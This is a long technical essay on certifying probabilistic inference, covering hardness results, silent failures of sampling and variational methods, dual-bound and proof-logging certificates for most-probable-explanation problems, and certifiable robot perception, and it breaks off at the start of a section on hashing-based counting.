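# Certificates of accuracy and proofs of optimality for probabilistic inference

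## What a certificate is, and why probabilistic inference usually lacks one

Probabilistic inference means computing probabilities, likely explanations or random samples from a probabilistic model, which is an assumed probability distribution over the variables of a problem. A medical program that turns symptoms into probabilities of diseases does this, as does a self-driving car that estimates whether a pedestrian will step into the road. Exact answers take too long to compute for many models of realistic size, so practitioners use approximate methods, most of which return a number without indicating how wrong it may be.

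A certificate is extra output that lets an independent program, the checker, confirm that an answer meets a stated claim without trusting the program that produced the answer. Computer scientists have had certificates for many problems in logic, graph theory and optimization for decades. Probabilities are harder to certify, partly for mathematical reasons and partly because researchers have put speed first.

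### Four tasks on one small network

A Bayesian network is a probabilistic model in the form of a graph. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given its parents (the variables with arrows into it), and the probability of a full configuration is the product of the matching table entries. The variables in a standard example are rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. Stefano Ermon's *Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees* multiplies 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.99 to get the weight of the configuration in which all three are true. These factors can be read as the probability that the sprinkler runs when it rains (0.01), that it rains (0.2), and that the grass is wet when both happen (0.99). The other entries usually given for this example are 0.4 for the sprinkler running on a dry day and, for wet grass, 0.9 with the sprinkler alone, 0.8 with rain alone and 0 with neither.

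Now suppose someone looks out and sees wet grass. Four configurations remain to consider:

| Rain | Sprinkler | Weight | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00198 | 0.004 |
| yes | off | 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.1584 | 0.353 |
| no | on | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.288 | 0.642 |
| no | off | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

The first task is to compute the sum of the weights, here 0.448, which is called the partition function or, in Bayesian statistics, the marginal likelihood. Dividing each weight by this sum gives the last column, the posterior, which is the distribution over the unknowns given the observation. The second task is to find the probability of an event, such as rain given wet grass, which is 0.004 + 0.353, or 0.358 if the terms are added before rounding. The third is to find the most probable explanation, the configuration with the highest probability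 given the evidence, which here is no rain and the sprinkler on. The fourth is to draw random samples from the posterior. On average, about 64 in 100 samples will have the sprinkler on without rain, and about one in 226 will have both.

All of this takes a minute by hand because the table has four rows. A model with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ configurations, which is about 10³⁰⁰ for n = 1,000.

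### How hard the tasks are

There is often a faster way to add up the rows, but results from the 1990s make it very unlikely that one exists for every network, because a Bayesian network can encode a logical formula. Suppose a formula has n yes-or-no variables and is true when all of its clauses, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", hold. In the network, each variable is a fair coin flip, each clause has a node that is true exactly when the clause holds, and a last node F is true exactly when every clause holds. The probability that F is true is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ.

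Deciding whether that probability is above zero tells us whether the formula has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard hard problem in NP, the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly. Gregory Cooper concluded in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP, as Huggins (2013) recounts in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. Computing the probability of F exactly also counts the formula's solutions, which makes exact inference #P-hard. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is much harder. Dan Roth's *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* proves that counting stays intractable even for monotone formulas, which contain no negations and can therefore be satisfied by setting every variable to true.

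Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating a conditional probability is NP-hard, in either of the two usual senses that Huggins gives. An absolute approximation of a probability p lies between p − ε and p + ε, and a relative one lies between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). The relative case is easy to see because a relative approximation of zero has to be zero, so a relative approximation is enough to tell formulas with solutions from formulas without.

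The absolute case needs one more fair coin, Y. The evidence E is true if either Y is heads and the formula holds, or Y is tails and n + 10 further coins all land heads. If the formula has no solution, the probability of Y being heads given E is exactly 0. If it has at least one solution, the first situation is at least 1,024 times as likely as the second, so the probability is above 0.999. A program that kept its absolute error below 0.5 on every network could therefore solve satisfiability, and the textbook section *Probabilistic Inference* gives the same limit of 0.5. Huggins explains that even a fast randomized algorithm that succeeded with high probability would imply that randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly, which few theorists believe.

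(Huggins also credits Roth with showing that relative approximation is #P-complete. That looks like a slip. Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that one can count approximately with a number of calls to a solver for NP problems that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. That was still far too many calls to be practical on large formulas, but it puts approximate counting well below exact counting on the usual assumptions. Ermon's own hashing method works in the gap between the two.)

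Shimony's *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* shows that finding the most probable explanation, also called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) configuration, is NP-hard as well. But this task requires finding one best configuration rather than summing over all of them, which matters a great deal for certification. Sampling is also hard, because a sample from the posterior given that F is true is a satisfying assignment.

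These results concern the worst case, and *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning*, which reviews both, rightly argues that faster methods are still worth seeking. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, tie the hardness to networks with extreme conditional probabilities, arbitrarily close to 0. According to Huggins, their randomized algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for each value of each variable, the ratio of the largest to the smallest probability in its table stays below a polynomial in the size of the network. The sprinkler network breaks this condition because of a single entry, the 0 for wet grass with neither cause. Near-certain rules let a network imitate logic, but unfortunately they are also common in engineered systems, where a valve is either open or shut.

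Loosening the requirements does not reliably make inference easier. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* examines several looser notions of counting that people had adopted in the hope of getting speed with rigorous guarantees, and finds that they bring no real reduction in complexity.

### Answers that carry no sign of their own error

Approximate methods usually give no indication when they have failed, which makes the hardness of inference more difficult to tolerate. The sprinkler network is large enough to demonstrate such undisclosed failures.

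The simplest method is to simulate the network many times and count how often an event happens. By a standard bound, 3 ln(2/δ)/(ε²p) independent runs bring the estimate within a fraction ε of the true probability p, with probability at least 1 − δ. For wet grass, with p = 0.448, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, that is about 5,100 runs. For an event with a probability of one in a million, it is 2.3 billion. The bound also depends on p, which is the unknown quantity being estimated. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that even deciding whether the required number of runs is finite is NP-hard, because it is finite only if p is above zero. Ermon gives an example of the same problem in counting, a formula with 10⁶⁰ solutions among 10³⁰⁰ assignments. A random guess hits a solution with probability 10⁻²⁴⁰, so a sampler would report zero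 solutions for as long as anyone could run it.

Markov chain Monte Carlo, a more sophisticated method, takes a random walk over configurations whose long-run frequencies match the posterior. In Gibbs sampling, one version of it, each step redraws one variable given the current values of the others. For example, if wet grass is the evidence and the walk starts from "no rain, sprinkler on", the sprinkler has to stay on as long as there is no rain, since something must have wet the grass. With the sprinkler on, each redraw of rain comes up "yes" with probability 0.00198/0.28998, about 0.007, so the odds are roughly even that the walk never leaves its starting point in 100 rounds. If it stays there, the samples all agree and the estimated probability of rain is 0, although the true value is 0.358.

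Running the chain longer fixes this case. But if the sprinkler ran in the rain with probability one in a million instead of 0.01, the posterior would hardly change, and the average wait for the first rain would grow to about 1.5 million rounds. Samples from a stuck chain look just like samples from a network in which rain is impossible, and judging whether a chain has converged is in general a hard computational problem.

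Variational methods replace the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. In the "mean field" version, the simpler distribution treats the variables as independent. On the sprinkler network, "no rain, sprinkler off" has posterior probability 0, and under the usual measure of closeness the approximation must also give it probability 0. An independent distribution can do this only by fixing one of the two variables. The better choice is to fix the sprinkler as on, which gives a probability of rain of 0.007. This solution yields a valid lower bound of 0.290 on the partition function, which is 0.448, but the calculation doesn't show how large the gap is. Ermon notes that the distance between the posterior and its best simple approximation can be arbitrarily large.

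Neither example involved a programming mistake, and the methods did what they were designed to do. The abstract of a University of Texas at Austin project supported by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) describes much the same problem. It says that a useful approximation should come with "tight and conservative error bounds", and that most leading variational and Monte Carlo methods often fall short of that.

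The (ε, δ) guarantee, which recurs throughout the subject, is a better kind of promise. An algorithm with this guarantee returns an answer within a factor 1 + ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ over its random choices. Chavez and Cooper's BN-RAS, from *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks*, was an early step towards it. The user sets the tolerated error in advance, and the program uses the network's structure and contents to calculate how long it must run. But the guarantee is a theorem about the algorithm, so someone who receives only the number 0.358 cannot tell whether the sender ran that algorithm, ran it for long enough, or implemented it correctly.

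### Certifying algorithms

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs for ordinary computations whose outputs can be checked. A conventional program takes an input x and returns an output y. A certifying program also returns a certificate w, or witness, and a checker accepts the triple (x, y, w) only if w proves that y is a correct output for x.

In satisfiability, a solution is easy to certify, but proving that none exists can be hard. Ermon's slides contain the formula (x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₁) and (not x₁ or x₃). The assignment x₁ = true, x₂ = false, x₃ = true is its own certificate, because anyone can confirm that it satisfies the three clauses by reading through them. The four clauses (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b), (not a or not b) have no solution, and proving this requires an argument that covers all assignments. Resolution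 is a rule for building such arguments. It takes one clause that contains a variable and another that contains its negation, and derives the clause made of everything else in the two. Here the first two clauses yield "a", the last two yield "not a", and those two yield the empty clause, a contradiction. A checker can easily confirm each step separately, but as McConnell and colleagues note, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

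Probabilities are hard to certify because a probability is a sum, and a proof that a sum is right has to account for what is absent from it as well as what is present. McConnell and colleagues show that if a yes-or-no problem has short, quickly checkable certificates for both answers, it lies in both NP and coNP. Hardly anyone believes that "is this probability above one half?" is in both classes, because counting reduces to it. We should therefore expect some certificates for exact answers on arbitrary networks to be enormous. McConnell and colleagues do not treat this as a reason to give up on hard problems, and it isn't one, because many real instances have certificates of manageable size.

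A checker should be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a stated small probability. Soundness depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to be reliable. This includes the checker, the encoding of the problem and, for randomized methods, the source of random bits. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues write in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* that the checker "is all the user has to trust". That is nearly right for their purposes, but the checker must also test the right property. McConnell and colleagues give the example of sorting, where the checker must confirm that the output list is in order and also compare it with the original input. Otherwise, a program that always returned the same sorted list would pass.

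Certificates are useful in practice because users need to trust only a small checker. In LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, the module that finds maximum matchings in graphs has 280 lines of code and its checker has 26. The module that tests whether a graph is planar (drawable without crossing edges) has 900 lines and its checker has 130. LEDA's developers turned to certificates after a bug in the planarity module. In 1991 they had implemented a planarity algorithm that had a well-known correctness proof. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program declared non-planar, along with a planar drawing of it, and they took some days to find the bug. Their first certifying version ran in quadratic instead of linear time, but they later developed a faster one.

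### Proof, certificate, test

The LEDA story separates three kinds of assurance that people tend to run together.

A proof that an algorithm is correct covers every input, but LEDA's developers implemented a proven algorithm incorrectly, so the proof has to extend to the code. McConnell and colleagues add that, strictly speaking, it has to extend to the compiler, operating system and processor as well. A certificate covers only one output on one input, but one can check it even if the program that found the answer is complicated, secret or buggy. Many checkers are simple enough to prove correct, which combines the two approaches where doing so takes the least work.

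Statistical testing means running a program on inputs with known answers and measuring how often it is right. Most software is checked this way. Testing cannot show that a program has no bugs, and some bugs are basic. Mathematica 4.2 returned 2 when told to minimize x subject to x = 1 and x = 2, even though no x satisfies both constraints. Testing is also weaker for inference than for most tasks, because the answers are mostly known only for small or specially structured models. A sampler that has done well on a hundred networks of twenty variables may still get stuck on one with two thousand.

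An (ε, δ) guarantee counts as a proof rather than a certificate. Turning it into a certificate that an outsider can check for a single run is difficult because randomized algorithms are harder to certify than deterministic ones.

### Ermon's case for certificates of accuracy

The most explicit argument for funding work on certificates comes from Ermon's project under the AI safety grants of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The institute's grant record, *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents* (2023), lists a recommended grant of $250,000, though the project was already producing papers in 2016. The argument starts from agents that act in the world, such as cars that must estimate whether another car will change lane. It holds that their safety depends on an accurate probabilistic model and sound reasoning from it.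 Exact methods reason soundly but do not scale, and the approximate methods that do scale usually lack formal guarantees. The project therefore set out to develop scalable, sound methods that deliver "certificates" of accuracy, as in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software.

Ermon's slide talk *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents*, which shares the project's title, proposes applying tools from logical reasoning and combinatorial optimization to statistics and machine learning. According to the talk, the first two fields already had soundness and certificates of optimality, but whether the other two could have them was an open question. The new algorithms were meant to handle extreme, unsafe events, among other things.

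Ermon writes in *Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees* that an answer of 0.546781 in place of 0.546780 may well be fine, but confusing 0.01 with 0.96 typically is not. Smaller errors can matter too. Interviewed for the Future of Life Institute's *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability*, he described a car that has a probability of 0.1 of cutting into the lane. If the computer arrives at 0.01 instead, the result might be a fatal decision. Suppose a collision is 50 times as bad as braking. Braking is then worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 0.02, so the computer does not brake when it should. The absolute error is only 0.09, so a certificate of accuracy to within 0.1 would still be valid for this answer. Rare dangers therefore call for a relative bound, or at least a trustworthy upper bound.

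I find Ermon's logic more convincing than the priority he gives the problem. His examples show that bad inference from a good probabilistic model could kill someone, but not how often that happens compared with failures caused by a bad model. As the Future of Life Institute notes in its article on self-driving cars, if the model leaves out the black ice on the road, no reasoning system will make a safe decision. A certificate can't correct that omission, but it can rule out bad inference as the cause of an error, which seems worth having in a system whose errors are otherwise hard to trace. Ermon says that most computer scientists do not expect an optimal algorithm for all probabilistic models, which is consistent with the hardness results.

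A proposal in the same funder's files takes the other route, proof of the algorithm. In *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*, Aiken (2015) proposed to implement four standard inference methods, including Gibbs sampling and mean field, and to prove formally that each implementation meets its specification. He worried that AI software seems to degrade gracefully when it contains implementation errors, so that testing will hardly ever expose them. A proof would solve that problem, but Aiken also observes that each method has a very different notion of correctness. In the sprinkler network, a flawless implementation of mean field would still report 0.007 for rain, and a flawless Gibbs sampler would still have about an even chance of reporting 0 after 100 rounds. Proving that an implementation meets its specification therefore does not ensure an accurate answer unless the specification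 limits the answer's error.

We can ask four questions about any certificate: what it certifies, what we must still trust, how much work it takes to check, and what it leaves unproved. A satisfying assignment certifies that a formula has a solution. We must still trust a checker of a few lines and whoever translated the problem into the formula. Checking takes one pass through the clauses. The assignment doesn't prove how many other solutions there are, and a probability depends on that number.

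## Proving that the most probable explanation has been found

Finding the most probable explanation is the easiest of the four tasks to certify, because it involves a maximum rather than a sum. Anyone can multiply a proposed configuration's table entries to get its weight, which is a lower bound on the highest weight. In the sprinkler network with wet grass, "no rain, sprinkler on" has weight 0.288, so the highest weight is at least 0.288. The proof must also show that no configuration weighs more, and with a thousand variables there are too many configurations to check one by one.

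An upper bound on the optimum usually comes from solving a relaxation, an easier problem whose optimum is never worse than that of the original. If a configuration's value equals this bound, the configuration must be optimal. If it falls short, the difference, called the optimality gap, limits how much better any other configuration could be.

### An upper bound that anyone can check

With the evidence fixed, the sprinkler network reduces to two tables. The first gives the probability of rain, which is 0.2 for rain and 0.8 for no rain. The second gives the joint probability of the sprinkler's state and wet grass, given whether it rained. Its entries are 0.0099 for rain with the sprinkler on, 0.792 for rain with it off, 0.36 for no rain with it on, and 0 for no rain with it off.

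A crude relaxation takes the largest entry of each table without requiring the entries to have the same value for rain. This gives an upper bound of 0.8 × 0.792, or about 0.634, which is more than twice 0.288. The bound is loose because the entry from the first table is for "no rain" and the entry from the second is for "rain".

Multiplying the first table's entry for rain by 3 and dividing the second table's two entries for rain by 3 leaves the weight of every configuration unchanged, because the 3s cancel. The first table now contains 0.6 and 0.8, and the largest entry of the second is 0.36, so the upper bound falls to 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288. That equals the weight of "no rain, sprinkler on", which is therefore optimal. The number 3 is the certificate, and a recipient who has the network can repeat the calculation without knowing how the sender found it. Any number from 2.2 to 4 would have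 worked.

The same trick works for any pairwise model, a probabilistic model whose tables each involve one or two variables. Taking logarithms turns the product of entries into a sum, so a configuration x has the score

f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

For each pair ij and each of its two variables, choose a multiplier, written δᵢⱼ→ᵢ(xᵢ), with one number for every value of the variable. Add it to the variable's table and subtract it from the pair's table:

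f(x) = Σᵢ [θᵢ(xᵢ) + Σⱼ δᵢⱼ→ᵢ(xᵢ)] + Σᵢⱼ [θᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) − δᵢⱼ→ᵢ(xᵢ) − δᵢⱼ→ⱼ(xⱼ)].

Every multiplier appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the equation holds for all x. Maximizing each bracket separately never gives a smaller total than maximizing them together. The sum of the separate maxima is therefore an upper bound, called the dual bound, on the best score.

This argument holds for any multipliers. A bad choice gives a bound that is loose but still valid, which is why the multipliers can serve as a certificate. Checking them takes one pass through the tables, but finding good ones takes longer. *Tightening LP Relaxations for MAP using Message Passing* (Sontag, Meltzer and colleagues, 2012) uses an algorithm that passes messages between neighbouring parts of the graph and never raises the bound. The algorithm may stall before the bound reaches its lowest possible value, but whenever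 the bound equals the score of some configuration, that configuration is a most probable explanation.

If a gap of 0.1 in natural logarithms remains, the best configuration is at most e^0.1, or about 1.11, times as probable as the one found.

### A triangle with a gap

Sometimes no choice of multipliers closes the gap. One example has three binary variables, and each pair scores 1 if its members differ. At least two of the variables must be equal, so at most two pairs can differ and the best score is 2.

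The lowest dual bound is 3. It equals the optimum of the local linear relaxation, which replaces a configuration with a small probability table for every variable and every pair, and requires only that each pair's table agree with the tables of its two variables. In the triangle, the tables can make each variable 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each pair (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability. These tables all agree, and every pair differs with certainty, for a score of 3. But no distribution over the three variables together could produce them. The relaxation allows them because its constraints are only local, and the contradiction appears only when all three pairs are considered together.

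Adding the constraint that at most two of the three pairs can differ lowers the bound to 2 and closes the gap. More generally, we can require the pair tables of three variables to come from a single joint table, but that table can be very large. In the protein design problems that Sontag and colleagues discuss, each variable has about 100 values, so a joint table for three has about a million entries. They therefore add one triplet at a time, choosing the one with the largest guaranteed improvement in the bound. This improvement is the sum of the three pair tables' separate maxima minus the maximum of their sum. In the triangle with all multipliers at zero, it is 3 − 2 = 1.

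These gaps are common in practice. An earlier study of 97 protein design problems found the optimum with the standard relaxation in only 2 cases. Sontag and colleagues added triplets and found provably optimal configurations for nearly all the problems in their own experiments on protein structure and stereo vision. But including all triplets is too slow even for graphs of moderate size, according to *Efficiently Searching for Frustrated Cycles in MAP Inference* (2012), whose algorithm instead searches for violated constraints on cycles of any length.

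### Branch and bound as a proof by cases

Another way to close the gap is to split the problem into cases. Suppose a solver has found a configuration of the triangle with score 2 and wants to show that no configuration scores higher. If x₁ = 0, the score is x₂ + x₃, plus 1 if x₂ and x₃ differ. Checking the four possible values of (x₂, x₃) shows that this last term is at most 2 − x₂ − x₃, so the total is at most 2. If x₁ = 1, the score is (1 − x₂) + (1 − x₃) plus the same last term, which is also at most x₂ + x₃, so the total is again at most 2. Since x₁ can only be 0 or 1, 2 is optimal.

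A branch-and-bound solver computes an upper bound for the whole problem. If the bound is higher than the value of the best configuration found so far, the solver fixes a variable and treats the resulting cases separately. It abandons a case once the case's bound is no higher than the best value found or its constraints contradict each other. The finished search tree is a proof by cases. A checker must confirm that the cases cover every configuration and that the bound holds at every leaf. The number of leaves can grow exponentially, which reflects the NP-hardness of the problem.

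The solver toulbar2 works on such problems directly, reading Bayesian networks and other graphical models. According to its description in the *Proceedings of the 2026 XCSP3 Competition* (2026), it bounds the quality of its solution even when it fails to prove optimality. But a printed bound or the word "optimal" is only a claim that a suitable tree exists, and the solver has to write down the tree to make that claim checkable.

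### Writing the proof down

A solver's answer is harder to trust when its arithmetic is inexact. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) observes that virtually all solvers for mixed-integer programs (linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers) use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits, and accept small violations of the constraints. A tiny error in a bound can make the solver discard the branch that contains the true optimum. The tolerances can also make it accept an invalid solution. Suppose the constraint x ≤ 1,000,000·y is meant to keep x at 0 unless a switch y is on. If the solver treats anything within a millionth of a whole number as whole, y = 0.000001 counts as "off", and x can still be 1.

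Proof logging addresses both rounding errors and ordinary bugs. The solver records each step of its reasoning in a file, which a separate program checks. A modern solver can have several hundred thousand lines of code, and *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) calls a formal guarantee for such an implementation unrealistic.

For integer programs, the main format is VIPR, which Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, designed to need very few rules. It flattens the search tree into a list of inequalities, each with a reason. One of their examples has whole-number variables and the constraints 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1, 3x₁ − 4x₂ ≤ 2 and −x₁ + 6x₂ ≤ 3. The fractions x₁ = 10/17, x₂ = −1/17 satisfy all three, but no whole numbers do. The certificate runs as follows:

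1. Assume x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0. Then 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 0, which contradicts the first constraint.
2. Assume x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 1. Then −x₁ + 6x₂ ≥ 6, which contradicts the third.
3. Every whole number x₂ falls under one of these assumptions, so x₁ ≤ 0 is impossible.
4. Assume x₁ ≥ 1. The second constraint gives x₂ ≥ 1/4, hence x₂ ≥ 1 because x₂ is whole. The second and third constraints together give 14x₂ ≤ 11, a contradiction.
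5. Every whole number x₁ falls under one of the two assumptions about it, so there is no solution.

The checker must be able to add multiples of inequalities, round a bound when every term on the left side is an integer, and merge two cases that cover all possibilities. A proof that a configuration is optimal uses these same rules to derive either a contradiction from the assumption that a better one exists or a bound equal to the configuration's score.

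Cheung and colleagues tried this on 107 problems. On the 39 easier ones that both versions of their exact solver finished within an hour, certificates raised the average solving time from 23 to 48 seconds, partly because the certifying version used slower bounding methods. Checking took about 12 seconds. Certificate files can be large but very redundant. One shrank from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes because the first bound was enough to prove the solution optimal, and the long search had been needed only to find that solution.

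Version 10.0 of SCIP, an open-source solver, added an official exact mode that can write VIPR certificates. On a standard benchmark with a two-hour limit, SCIP solved 342 runs with its default settings and 161 in exact mode. Where both succeeded, exact mode took about 6.8 times as long on average, partly because many of the usual speed-ups don't have exact versions yet. Its certificates don't normally cover presolving, the simplification of the problem before the search. The checker can confirm that the final solution is feasible for the original problem, but the proof that nothing better exists applies to the simplified one. According to Hojny and colleagues, a separate certificate can cover presolving for problems with only binary variables and whole-number coefficients.

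### Pseudo-Boolean proofs

VeriPB, another proof system with its own checker, works with linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, known as pseudo-Boolean constraints. Its basic rules are addition, multiplication, and division with rounding up, and they are enough to prove the constraint that closed the gap in the triangle. Let e₁₂ be 1 if x₁ and x₂ are equal, and define e₁₃ and e₂₃ likewise. If x₁ and x₂ are both 0 they are equal, so x₁ + x₂ + e₁₂ ≥ 1. Write E for e₁₂ + e₁₃ + e₂₃. Adding the three inequalities of this kind gives

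2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + E ≥ 3.

Dividing by 2 and rounding every number up gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + E ≥ 2. The same steps with the values 0 and 1 exchanged give (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) + (1 − x₃) + E ≥ 2. Adding the two inequalities gives 3 + 2E ≥ 4, so E ≥ 1/2. Since E is a whole number, it must be at least 1, which means that at least one pair is equal and at most two can differ. Without the rounding, the same additions would give only E ≥ 0, which allows all three pairs to differ, just as the local relaxation did.

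VeriPB proofs also cover MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula at the lowest total cost. Finding the most probable explanation can be written as a MaxSAT problem in which choosing a table entry of probability p costs −log p and combinations with probability 0 are forbidden. The costs must be whole numbers, so the logarithms have to be scaled and rounded, and the certificate doesn't cover that step. The rounding error is easy to bound, though. With 1,000 tables and logarithms rounded to six decimal places, the total for any configuration is off by at most 0.0005. A certified optimum of the rounded problem therefore has at least e^−0.001, or 99.9%, of the highest probability.

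The most encouraging measurements come from Koops, Le Berre and colleagues, in *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*, who added logging to two leading pseudo-Boolean solvers, RoundingSat and Sat4j. VeriPB first expands each proof into very simple steps, and then CakePB, a checker with a formal correctness proof that extends to its machine code, confirms them. Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2025), in *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)*, did the same kind of work for the MaxSAT solver MaxCDCL, using VeriPB alone for the check. The medians differ a great deal:

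| Solver | Work | Extra solving time for logging | Checking time as a multiple of solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat4j (cutting planes) | Koops and colleagues | 2.6% | 0.54 |
| RoundingSat | Koops and colleagues | 2.7% | 1.43 |
| Sat4j (resolution) | Koops and colleagues | 9.7% | 1.33 |
| MaxCDCL | Vandesande and colleagues | 19% | 43 |

Some cases were much worse than the medians. Checking one Sat4j proof took 338 times as long as solving the problem, and a tenth of the MaxCDCL runs took more than 4.6 times as long with logging as without. The checker finished checking 485 of MaxCDCL's 695 proofs and ran out of time or memory on the rest. *Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing* (2024) reports an average logging overhead of 46% for preprocessing.

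*The Refutation Gap* (2026) describes certified optimality as "competition infrastructure" rather than an aspiration. That seems fair for pseudo-Boolean solvers but is premature for branch-and-bound MaxSAT. Vandesande and colleagues themselves consider checking too computationally demanding for practical use there, though they expect a new checker to help.

Logging has also exposed bugs. Koops and colleagues found errors in RoundingSat that extensive testing had missed, some of which did not make its answers wrong. In one case, the solver had already established that any better solution must have an objective value at least 1 lower than the best so far, but it derived a constraint that ignored this. The constraint was true but weaker than it should have been, so comparing final answers would not have caught the bug. It came to light because the proof did not match the solver's own records.

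The checker and the encoding are the main parts that must still be trusted. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) warns that a VIPR check establishes correctness only for the integer program written in the certificate file. If a script that turns a Bayesian network into constraints swaps two table entries, the checker will accept a proof about the wrong network.

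### Certifiable perception in robotics

Robots solve a continuous version of the same problem. A robot estimates its pose (its position and orientation) by searching for the pose that makes its sensor readings most probable. The standard software starts from a guess and improves it step by step, so it can stop at an estimate that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Xu, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) say in *Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization* that these methods often return "egregiously wrong" estimates without warning.

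Many such problems amount to minimizing a quadratic cost xᵀQx subject to quadratic equations xᵀAⱼx = bⱼ, some of which force part of x to be a valid rotation. Because this is a minimization, the bounds trade places: any valid pose gives an upper bound on the lowest cost, and the relaxation gives a lower one. Multipliers are again the certificate. Choose a number λⱼ for each equation so that the matrix S = Q − Σⱼ λⱼAⱼ is positive semidefinite, meaning that xᵀSx is never negative. Then every valid x satisfies

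xᵀQx = xᵀSx + Σⱼ λⱼbⱼ ≥ Σⱼ λⱼbⱼ.

If a pose's cost equals this lower bound, no pose has a lower cost. Otherwise, the difference limits how far the pose's cost can be above the minimum. Checking the certificate requires testing a single matrix and adding up a list of numbers. Robotics software normally does this in floating-point arithmetic, so "never negative" allows for a small tolerance, and the guarantee is weaker than that of an exact proof log.

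The matching Shor relaxation replaces the products of the unknowns with the entries of a matrix Z, which must be positive semidefinite but no longer has to equal xxᵀ for some x. If the optimal Z still equals xxᵀ for some x, the relaxation is tight and x is the optimal pose. *A QCQP-Representable IMU Pre-Integration Factor for Certifiable State Estimation* (2026) notes that few relaxations in robotics are tight by construction, so a relaxation may need tightening first, as the triangle's did.

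Outliers make the problem much harder. A vision system may match the corner of a table in one image to the corner of a window in the next, and the estimator must work out which matches to ignore. With 100 matches, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets to ignore. Tight relaxations for problems with outliers existed only for a few special cases until Heng Yang and Luca Carlone gave a general recipe in *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2020): construct a tight relaxation, let a fast heuristic propose a pose, and use the dual multipliers to check whether the pose is optimal. The heuristic doesn't have to be reliable, because the check doesn't depend on how the pose was found.

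Their later *Certifiably Optimal Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (2021) uses a sequence of ever larger relaxations that applies whenever the cost and constraints are polynomials. Each relaxation bounds the suboptimality of the estimate, and under mild conditions the gap vanishes once the relaxation is large enough. But that relaxation may be too large to solve. Xu and colleagues write that general-purpose solvers for semidefinite programs handle a few thousand dimensions at most, while common mapping problems have tens to hundreds of thousands of variables.

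Large-scale methods get around this by writing Z as YYᵀ, where Y has only a few columns, and optimizing Y with fast local methods. The smaller problem can have false optima, so the algorithm tests the result and adds columns until the certificate holds. Until recently, building such an estimator took experts months. Xu and colleagues showed that the smaller problem has the same graph structure as the original, so engineers can build the estimator in standard robotics software. They report that this takes hours and produces estimators equivalent to the best hand-made ones. The relaxations tend to be exact only when the sensor noise is not too large, so the certificate is most likely to fail on noisy data. The robot's software can detect the failure and slow the robot down or take another measurement.

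### When the optimal explanation misleads

All these certificates take the probabilistic model as given. Suppose a robot measures its distance to a wall three times and gets 10.0, 10.1 and 50 metres, the last because the beam bounced off a mirror. If the model assumes bell-curve noise with the same spread each time, the most probable distance is the average, 23.4 metres. A solver can prove that this estimate is optimal under the model, even though it is off by more than 13 metres.

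Even when the probabilistic model is correct, the most probable explanation may have a very low probability. If 100 independent variables each take their more likely value with probability 0.6, the most probable configuration has a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²³, so it is almost certainly not the true one.

The most probable explanation can also depend on how finely the variables describe the world. In the sprinkler network, the best explanation of wet grass is "no rain, sprinkler on", with a posterior probability of 0.642. Suppose the sprinkler has two equally likely settings, low and high, that wet the grass equally well. That explanation then splits into two configurations of 0.321 each, and "rain, sprinkler off", at 0.353, becomes the most probable explanation. The answer has switched from no rain to rain, even though the probability of rain is still 0.358. Both answers can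 be proved optimal, each for its own version of the network. A user who needs the probability of rain has to bound a sum over configurations, and proofs of optimality can help with that only after randomization.

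## From proofs of optimality to a guaranteed probability

A probability is a ratio of two sums of weights, and a solver that proves it has found the most probable explanation has established only the largest term of such a sum. *Taming the Curse of Dimensionality* (Ermon, Gomes and colleagues, 2013) introduced WISH (Weighted-Integrals-And-Sums-By-Hashing), an algorithm that estimates the whole sum by running such a solver on randomly altered versions of the problem.

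### A sum from a few of its terms

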